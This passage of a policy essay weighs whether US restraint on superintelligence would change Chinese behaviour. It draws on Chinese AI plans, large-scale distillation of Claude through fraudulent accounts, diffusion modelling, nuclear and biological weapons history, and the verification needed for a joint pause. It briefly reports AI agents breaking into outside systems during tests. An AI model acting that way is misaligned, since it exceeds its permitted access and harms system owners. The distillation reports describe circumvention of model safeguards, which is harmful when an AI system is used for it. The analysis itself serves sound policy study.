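China's official plans are mainly about putting AI to use. The AI Plus initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI applications through industry, boost the economy and ease the problems of an ageing population. Minval Politika gives its targets as 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it is unclear exactly what these percentages measure. The five-year plan China released in March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it.

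The wording of published plans is weak evidence, because a government could pursue superintelligence without announcing it. Its use of chips is harder to hide. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that a leading AI project depends on how much computing power it can concentrate in one place, and that China's chips, like America's, are divided among many companies. A state determined to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to pool its chips, but Transformer found no concerted move by China to do so.

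Spending points the same way but is harder to interpret. Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. They may be less interested in AGI, or they may be unable to get the chips. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that American export controls and limited capital both constrain Chinese developers. He added that the national programs focus on integrating AI into areas such as manufacturing, health care and government services. The Brookings commentary *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) concludes that the idea of a race oversimplifies what the two countries want.

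Some Chinese AI companies have more ambitious plans than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If he is right, these companies could help to build something very dangerous without thinking they are racing towards it.

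Chinese officials and their advisers also seem unwilling to stop. After the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry said Beijing saw no reason for a pause, according to Darth Sahara's (2026) summary, *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, later told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But he makes an exception that covers much of what the Americans fear. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

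Chinese officials also seem concerned. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatened human survival, though it did not call for slowing down, jacquesthibs notes. Guidelines the leadership issued in October call for monitoring and emergency-response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". They also promote wider use of AI and technological self-reliance, as VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains.

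This evidence supports a weak version of premise 1 much better than a strong one. China will very probably keep developing AI whatever the United States does, because it wants AI for economic growth and security. But the evidence does not show that China would build superintelligence just as soon and just as carelessly if the United States held back, and only that stronger claim supports premise 2.

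### Whether American racing supplies the motive

Grace Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how American talk of a race could produce one. AI companies tell officials in Washington that whoever leads in AI will rule the rest, and Chinese leaders can hear this too. If they believe it, they will expect falling behind to mean permanent subjection to a foreign power. That gives them reason to catch up or, if they think they can't, to stop everyone else, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips. American officials see China speeding up and conclude that they were right to race.

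The chip industry shows part of this cycle. After the United States restricted chip exports, China limited its own exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its domestic industry. But this was the third such fund, so China already wanted to make its own chips before the latest restrictions. China was also responding to American actions that hurt it, so its response is not evidence that speeches about superintelligence would have had the same effect.

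There is less evidence about the effect of race rhetoric itself. The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by saying that the United States was in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai had said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is the mechanism the critics have in mind, but the evidence is a single remark, and nobody can say how much influence those people would otherwise have had.

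The order of events also counts against the idea that the United States created China's AI ambition. China published its 2017 plan before most of the American talk of a race, which was partly a response to that plan. American conduct may still have strengthened China's ambition or changed its aim. A change of aim matters because a country trying to put AI in its factories takes different risks from one trying to reach superintelligence first.

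However, a change of tone in Washington may not weaken the motive. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who see both American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as ways of containing China. American restraint might still reassure Beijing if the United States gave something up, but announcing restraint while trying to widen the American lead, as Amodei proposed, probably won't.

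### What the follower takes from the leader

Diffusion, the flow of methods, models and knowledge from the leading developer to those behind it, can speed up a rival whatever its motives. Gan divides a follower's monthly progress into two parts:

follower's progress = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's, and δ is the fraction of that gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more computing power and its models get better at helping with research. Once the follower catches up, it has nothing left to copy, so the second term falls to zero.

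Because diffusion fades as the gap closes, a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. Suppose a follower is six months behind, is keeping pace with the leader, and gets four fifths of its progress from diffusion. If its own research continues at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ,

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. Here *u* is 4 and δ is 0.8/6, or about 13 percent a month, so *T* is about 12 months. In the first six months the follower closes about 70 percent of the gap. The remaining 30 percent takes another six months, because by then it has less and less to copy.

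In Gan's full model, where computing power grows and better models speed up research, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. A follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project and calculated the diffusion share consistent with both, so the 81 percent is implied by the model, not measured in China. In the constant-speed version, with the catch-up time still at 12 months, a four-month lag would raise the share to 94 percent and an eight-month lag would lower it to 58 percent.

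If we vary the share instead and keep the follower six months behind, the leader's room for restraint changes considerably:

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Months it needs to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 6.0 |

A leader that slows down can do better than one that stops. It stays in first place as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research would. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. Quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed, so the leader can match the follower by using 0.86 percent of its total computing power for capability research, instead of the usual 50 percent. If it uses only 0.5 percent, with a quarter of its computing power on safety, the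 follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

### Evidence of copying

The clearest evidence of diffusion in 2026 concerns distillation, in which developers train one AI model on outputs they prompt from another. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described the main accusations in Senate testimony in April. Anthropic had reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts. OpenAI and Google had also reported such attempts.

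By September Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. It said that operators linked to Alibaba had used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 151 million messages with its Claude models between May and July, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). It attributed another 12 million messages, exchanged within a fortnight, to DeepSeek. Two days before Anthropic's statement, American agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency had named six Chinese companies they accused of systematically mining American models since 2024.

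These figures show how much the companies tried to copy, not what they gained from it. War on the Rocks warns that distillation's share of China's progress would be hard to calculate because other factors also contribute. The accusers also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories stay close by distilling American models and exploiting gaps in export controls, and that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both. Anthropic would benefit commercially if the United States did so.

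The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. According to ChinaTalk, IFP reasons that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese competitors, which past experience suggests should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation removes about 6.5 months of that lead, leaving a gap close to the actual one of about seven months between public releases. ChinaTalk suspects that the total gain is somewhat larger, because Chinese developers also learn from published research, buy older training data more cheaply, and may benefit from theft. It prefers the term "drafting", after the cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

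IFP estimates how far behind Chinese developers would be without distillation, while Gan's 81 percent is the share of the follower's current speed that comes from diffusion, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But IFP's estimate can be used to check the 12-month catch-up time. If Chinese developers relying on their own work would be 13 months behind, they would need 13 months to reach today's American frontier by themselves. They can keep what they have already copied, so the real time should be shorter. Twelve months is therefore plausible, but towards the upper end of what IFP's figures allow.

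Copying also has limits. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that learning from others could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need months to train its own version. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, and they would hardly need to if copying gave them the answers. American companies are also making distillation harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

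### What a slowdown would take away

In one of two American policies that ChinaTalk examines, companies keep developing models but hold each one back for six more months before release. Chinese developers would then have six months less to learn from each model, and the American lead would probably survive or even grow. But the delay wouldn't slow the development of dangerous capabilities inside the laboratories, so it wouldn't address a loss of control that began there.

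If the American companies accepted limits on computing power or on using AI to automate research, capabilities would grow more slowly, but the companies would lose part of their lead. The lead would shrink less than the cut in computing power might suggest, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the previous one. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three, so giving up half of their computing power would shorten the companies' lead by about three months. ChinaTalk expects the lead to survive this too.

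A government could accept all this and still want to race, using secrecy to block the copying instead of slowing its own developers. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. Global risk then falls from 29 to 18 percent, but only if the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause with safety research.

Blocking access may also strengthen the rival's motive. American restrictions give Chinese policymakers a reason to build a fully self-reliant chip industry, as Brookings also describes. A commentary published by Fudan University interprets a White House memo against distillation as an attempt to keep access to advanced AI in line with American interests. Restrictions can therefore reduce a rival's means while increasing its motive, and which effect is stronger may depend on how quickly China could replace what it can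 no longer obtain.

Some of what the follower copies could make the world safer. In Gan's model, if the leader takes its longest possible pause and the follower's program stays dangerous until it finishes, global risk is 94 percent. That risk falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. A state could lower its rival's risk by continuing safety research during a pause and publishing the results.

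### Two decisions about nuclear weapons

The United States has twice had to decide whether to proceed with a dangerous weapon because a rival might build one. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German atomic bomb. In 1942 German officials decided against an all-out effort and kept their program at the scale of laboratory research. Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg in late 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The American project continued and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

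Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb program. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled why others stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. The German program had been a good reason to start, but by then there were other reasons to continue. If the Allies had learned in 1942 that Germany had given up, they might still have gone on. Similarly, evidence that China was not racing towards superintelligence might not change American policy if companies and officials had other reasons to continue by then.

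Mateusz is only partly right that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki caused the Soviet Union to develop its own nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union had already started a small program in 1943, after its spies reported on British and American work, and Stalin turned it into a crash program after Hiroshima. His scientists used detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and their first bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed an American design. The American project gave the Soviet Union much of its motive and much of the technical knowledge it used, but the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually without it.

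The Soviet test led to the second decision, whether to build a hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee to the US Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. Their proposal did not rely on trusting Stalin, because they thought that the United States would probably detect a Soviet hydrogen bomb test and that its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union ever used the new weapon.

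President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that reportedly lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. His reasoning assumed that because a rival could build the bomb, it would do so regardless of what the United States did.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought Truman had been right about Stalin. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that nothing could have dissuaded the Soviet leaders from developing the hydrogen bomb, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it. The Chinese experts who see American calls to slow down AI as containment are reacting similarly. Sakharov was guessing about a decision Stalin never had to make, but he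 had worked on the program since 1948 and had no reason to flatter Stalin.

If he was right, premise 1 was true in 1950, but it did not follow that restraint would have been pointless or dangerous. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States had so many atomic bombs that it could have waited for a Soviet test and then built its own hydrogen bomb without serious danger. The Soviet Union had stepped up its work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, after Fuchs passed on information about American research, so American work had already helped to motivate the Soviet program by the time American advisers proposed restraint.

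Restraint may be harder with AI than it was with the hydrogen bomb, because other countries can detect a large nuclear test, whereas a government can train an AI model in an ordinary-looking data centre. But it may also be easier, because a Chinese leader who took *Qiushi*'s warning seriously would have a reason to hold back that Stalin lacked. Stalin had no reason to think that his own hydrogen bomb would escape his control and destroy the Soviet Union.

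### How much the rival would have to change

In the running example, global risk is 0.14 if we race and 0.20 if we stop. The 0.20 is the risk of the rival's program, which we assumed would be built in the same way whatever we did. If our restraint instead leads the rival to build more slowly and safely, it lowers global risk as long as the rival's risk falls below 0.14.

In this example, restraint makes the world safer only if the rival's risk falls by more than 30 percent, from 0.20 to below 0.14. If it fell only to 0.17, restraint would make the world more dangerous by 0.03, and if it fell to 0.10, restraint would make the world safer by 0.04. The required reduction is this large because the example assumes that our program is half as risky as the rival's. If both had a risk of 0.10, any reduction would be enough. In the parallel picture, stopping helps even if the rival changes nothing.

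We can use Gan's figures to estimate roughly how much delay would lower the risk from 0.20 to 0.14. If a follower learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate, it would need about nine more months. Suppose we stop, and the dangerous capability lies one month of progress beyond our present frontier. In the constant-speed version, a follower that had relied on diffusion for 80 percent of its progress would need 12 months to reach our frontier and another five to reach the capability on its own. It would have reached the capability in seven months if we had kept going, so stopping delays it by ten months, which is just enough. There would be no delay without diffusion, and growth in the follower's computing power would shorten any delay.

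A supporter of racing can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that restraint would slow China that much. China wants AI for its economy and its armed forces, and neither goal depends on what the United States builds. It can also keep what it has learned. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) warns that each generation of models that Chinese developers distill gives them lasting gains, just as AI may start to speed up AI research. If the United States stopped too late, China might be able to keep advancing without American models to copy.

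Restraint could also make the rival more eager. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If restraint narrowed the gap, that belief would become more reasonable. If Beijing then gathered the country's scattered computing power into one project, China's own research could replace much of what it had taken from American companies. The AI Futures Project thinks China could catch up or even take the lead if it concentrated its computing power better than the United States did.

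A partial slowdown can be worse than either racing or a proper pause, because it may give a reckless follower more time without making it more careful. In Gan's model, holding the leader's capability research to 2.5 percent of its computing power lowers global risk to 57 percent. If the leader cuts that share to 0.85 percent, it barely keeps its lead, and global risk rises to 72 percent, 59 points of which come from the follower. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. They also assume that the follower's research and safety effort continue on a fixed path, so they include the effect of diffusion but not any effect on the follower's motives.

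A government deciding whether to hold back therefore has to estimate how likely its restraint is to work. In the running example, if success would cut the rival's risk to 0.10 and failure would leave it at 0.20, restraint lowers global risk when the chance of success is above 60 percent. If failure would instead raise the rival's risk to 0.25, because the rival rushed to overtake the government's program, the chance of success would need to exceed 73 percent.

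## What one state's restraint does to rules and expectations

A state that holds back gives its rival less to copy. It may also change which risks other governments consider acceptable and which limits they are willing to adopt. Critics say the "someone else will build it anyway" argument omits this influence. The argument covers the accidents that a state's own program might cause, but it is based on the assumption that the state can't affect other countries' rules, although a country with one of the two leading programs helps make them.

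A state's marginal contribution to risk includes its rival's reaction, so the calculation should include the state's influence over rules. In the running example, suppose that if we stop, there is a probability *c* of an agreement that cuts the rival's risk to 0.05, and that otherwise the rival's risk stays at 0.20. Global risk is then 0.05*c* + 0.20(1 − *c*), or 0.20 − 0.15*c*. Stopping therefore leaves global risk lower than the 0.14 from racing only if *c* is above 0.4.

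That threshold assumes that racing never leads to an agreement. If racing had a 20 percent chance of leading to an equally good agreement, its risk would fall to 0.122, and *c* would have to exceed 0.52. A supporter of racing can argue that the chance is higher, because a rival that expects to lose has more reason to negotiate. Restraint therefore has to make rules much more likely than they would otherwise be.

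### How restraint could spread

Restraint influences others partly by example. The developer furthest ahead knows most about what its next system might do. If it gives up revenue and part of its lead because it thinks that system is dangerous, others learn more about the danger than they would from a speech.

One state's restraint can change what its rival expects it to do, or help create a norm that penalizes racing. In the trust game, changed expectations can be enough. If our restraint convinces the rival that the chance *q* of our holding back is 0.6 rather than 0.4, its best choice changes from racing to holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, expectations make no difference, so the penalty in lost trade, alliances or support at home would have to exceed the 1 that a state gains by racing. A smaller penalty still helps in the trust game, where a penalty of 0.4 lowers the value of *q*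 above which holding back is the best choice from 0.5 to 0.3.

Restraint can also make an offer of mutual limits credible. Companies train the leading American models, so a Chinese negotiator offered a joint slowdown could reasonably ask which law would make them comply. A government that already limits its own companies can point to the law that does so. Without such a law, an American president can promise little more than to try to make them comply. But a state that slows down first gives its rival less reason to bargain, because the rival gets the slowdown without conceding anything. A state can avoid this by passing a law whose limits take effect only when the rival adopts the same ones.

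A rival that races because it fears domination needs reassurance that it could survive coming second. In the Oxford model, that reassurance corresponds to lower enmity.

Finally, an agreement needs ways to check that both sides are keeping it. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan describes, the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only at audited sites. One state can develop and test such methods alone, starting with its own companies, without stopping its program. Suppose this effort slows our program slightly and lowers our chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.58. Global risk then rises from 0.14 to 0.142, and the effort is worthwhile if it adds just over 2 percentage points to the chance of the agreement. A government that thinks *c* is far too low to justify stopping may still have good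 reason to fund inspection methods.

### Making a promise believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure its adversaries. By "restraint" they mean a promise not to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI, which a state could make without slowing its AI development. They worry that a rival might attack the United States to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage.

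They give two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. A state's conduct today reveals little about what it would do once it had overwhelming power and other countries could no longer punish it. Its intentions may also change, because new people take office and people who gain power may want to use it.

These problems weaken most of the signals that states usually send. A public promise is credible if breaking it would hurt whoever made it, but American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, and a dominant country would have less need of its reputation abroad. A rival also learns nothing from seeing the United States spend money to show good intentions, because an aggressive United States would pay to avoid an attack just as a peaceful one would. The aggressive one would gain even more from being left alone until it is strong enough.

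Patell and Guest find more promise in deposits that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word and recover if it kept it. But the deposit would have to outweigh the gains from domination, and governments have little experience with such arrangements. A stronger guarantee would be to build AI systems that cannot or will not help subjugate another country, but nobody knows how to make a system refuse reliably. The United States would also have to prove that it had no hidden systems, and that the systems it declared would not help build successors without this limit.

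A rival that was certain of American dominance and hostility would therefore remain unconvinced, but no government can be certain of either. It doesn't know whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, or whether the United States would use it to destroy other states. As an illustration, if a rival put these probabilities at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, each given the ones before, it would see a 10 percent chance of the outcome it feared. A promise that only halved the last probability would reduce this to 5 percent, which might be enough to make an attack seem not worth the risk. For this reason, Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures that would each be too weak alone, such as regular diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave.

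They leave slowing down out of their proposal, but their reasoning suggests that it has an advantage as a signal. A state that plans to dominate others needs its lead more than a peaceful state does, so it loses more by giving up part of that lead. Unlike spending money, a slowdown could therefore help a rival tell which kind of state it faces. The rival has to be able to observe the slowdown, since an aggressive state could announce a pause and continue in secret.

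### Biological weapons and the withdrawals of 1991

The United States has tried unilateral restraint with other weapons. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons, but Soviet diplomats wanted one that also covered chemical weapons. They dropped this demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

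The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its program. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted that the weapons program had existed.

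Nixon's renunciation was genuine, but the Soviet weapons scientists who most needed convincing did not believe it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding their program more carefully. The convention provided for no inspections, so it gave neither side a way to check. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

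The convention, which now has more than 180 member countries, did create a rule. But most of those countries had no biological weapons to give up, so their membership is weak evidence that the American example changed any country's plans.

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush tried a similar approach with nuclear weapons. He announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to follow. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of deployment within about a year, whereas their START treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate. The 1991 pledges included no inspections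 either, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully carrying out some of them.

A more trustworthy government in Moscow cannot fully explain the difference, since the secret biological weapons program continued under Gorbachev. The two countries' interests were also closer in 1991 than in 1969. After the failed coup in August 1991, both governments feared losing control of warheads scattered across soon-to-be independent republics, so Gorbachev had his own reasons to bring them back. In 1969, American advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, but Soviet officials saw a use for them.

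The nuclear withdrawals were also harder to fake. Crews, allied governments and satellites could observe at least part of them, while a biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory. Bush's list was specific enough for Gorbachev to match item by item, and either side could have stopped if the other had not followed.

If Chinese and American leaders both came to fear losing control of their own AI systems, their motives would resemble those of 1991. But a training run, like a biological weapons program, is easy to hide. The United States could risk being wrong about Soviet biological weapons because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A government that believes premise 3, and thinks that second place in AI would mean domination, has no such protection if it is deceived.

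### What companies copied from each other

AI companies have been testing whether one developer's example influences others since 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

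The demanding part of the example, holding back regardless of competitors, did not last. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had set the example, dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

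Another pledge was more successful. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same. A company that accepts evaluators gives up some privacy and convenience, but it does not have to let a competitor overtake it. A company has the most reason to break a pledge to pause when a rival is close behind, because that is when pausing would hurt it most.

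On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. Less than three weeks after Amodei's announcement, all six companies had accepted some form of outside evaluation. The timing suggests his example helped, though the summer's incidents had given everyone a reason to act. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties or limits on speed. It would not slow the race in Gan's model of three competing AI companies, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

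Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three companies limits its capability research and the other two respond in their own interest. The starting point is again a race in which each company uses 50 percent of its computing power for this research and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Share used by the restrained company (%) | Share its rivals then use (%) | Probability of catastrophe (%) | If all three use the restrained share (%) | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved (%) |
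|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 | 30 |

Even a company that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27 percent of what a common rule would. Under Gan's payoff formula, that company's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, because it almost certainly loses the commercial prize. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles, because the rivals are safer and have one less serious competitor.

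These results are strong evidence against relying on restraint alone, but the model leaves out the influence that critics of racing have in mind. Its rivals respond only to the danger and their chances of winning, not to the restrained company's example, and no government passes a law because of that example. By the same payoff formula, a company should slow down to the 0.06 percent share if doing so has at least about a 9 percent chance of immediately producing a common rule that would not otherwise exist. The threshold is this low because each company's expected payoff under the rule is more than three times what it gets from racing.

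### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical descriptions that the two governments published. In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

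Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and, according to Bessent, agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Chinese side's more general account, Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026, citing the state news agency Xinhua).

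None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he said the two countries could create safeguards together, but repeated that whoever won the contest would win overall.

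The talks are poor evidence that restraint leads to rules, because they began while both countries were racing. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The talks do show that some kinds of cooperation are possible during a race. Incident reports and human control of weapons are easier to agree on than a slowdown because neither side has to give up its position in the race.

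A joint pause would be harder for China to accept because it would preserve the American lead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks together while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent gave him some reason to think so when he said, after returning from Shenzhen, that American laboratories had to stay ahead. If the United States gave up part of its lead first, a pause would leave China less far behind, which is one way restraint could raise *c*.

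The talks also illustrate Patell and Guest's point that intentions can change with the people in office. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". That is a limited assurance from a president with two years left in office. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that his party had just lost both chambers of Congress, which one analyst said had reduced his ability to keep his promises.

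### Why an agreement has a clock

If restraint did lead to a mutual pause, the pause would still have to last. In Gan's two-country model, both countries stop capability research during a joint pause but continue safety research. A joint pause of 12 months lowers global risk to 27 percent, only slightly less than the 29 percent the leader can achieve by pausing alone. But an agreement can last longer than the 12 months a leader can sustain alone, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

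During the pause, each country is tempted to advance in secret. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without the other finding out in time. If the other country does find out, it resumes development and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if the chance of discovery is 32 percent or more.

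Inspections cost money, and no country will pay more for them than the 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0) it gains from the agreement. If both countries pay as much as they are willing to, then at the price Gan assumes, inspections have a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret program within 6.89 months. If a secret program needs less time than this to overtake the leader, these inspections are too slow to deter it.

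At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Both countries continue to install chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. The gap between their models stays the same, but a secret program that starts later has more computing power and closes the gap sooner. It would need 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two. After month 18.9, it would need less than 6.89 months, so in Gan's main example cooperation is supportable only until then.

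| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

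These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and the paper does not present them as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the model's own scenario, a race is so dangerous that a country that discovered cheating would at first rather let the cheater win than resume development. Its threat to resume becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

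Growth in computing power drives AI progress, so an agreement that also stopped countries from installing new chips would slow that progress, though it might not stop it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better training data and algorithms would continue to improve AI even under a limit on computing power. Finke also thinks that unless the parties can technically block each other's AI development, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

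The table also shows a difficulty with giving up part of a lead to win China's agreement. A smaller lead makes a pause more attractive to the follower, but it leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time at Gan's assumed inspection cost. If inspections cost half as much, 3.45 months is enough, so an agreement could begin. Cheaper inspection methods can therefore make an agreement possible between two closely matched countries, and one country can start developing them while the race continues.

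Plan A calls for a five-year pause, much longer than any period in the table. An agreement that collapsed early would bring less safety than the running example assumes, so *c* would have to exceed 0.4 to justify stopping.

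## Whether states misjudge the accident risk of their own programs

According to premise 4, our program is no more dangerous than the rival's. In the running example, our chance of winning (*w*) is 0.6 and the risk from the rival's program (*b*) is 0.20. If the risk from our own program is *a*, global risk is 0.6*a* + 0.08 if we race and 0.20 if we stop. Racing therefore lowers global risk to 0.14 if *a* is 0.10, but raises it to 0.26 if *a* is 0.30. The break-even point is *a* = *b*, whatever our chance of winning.

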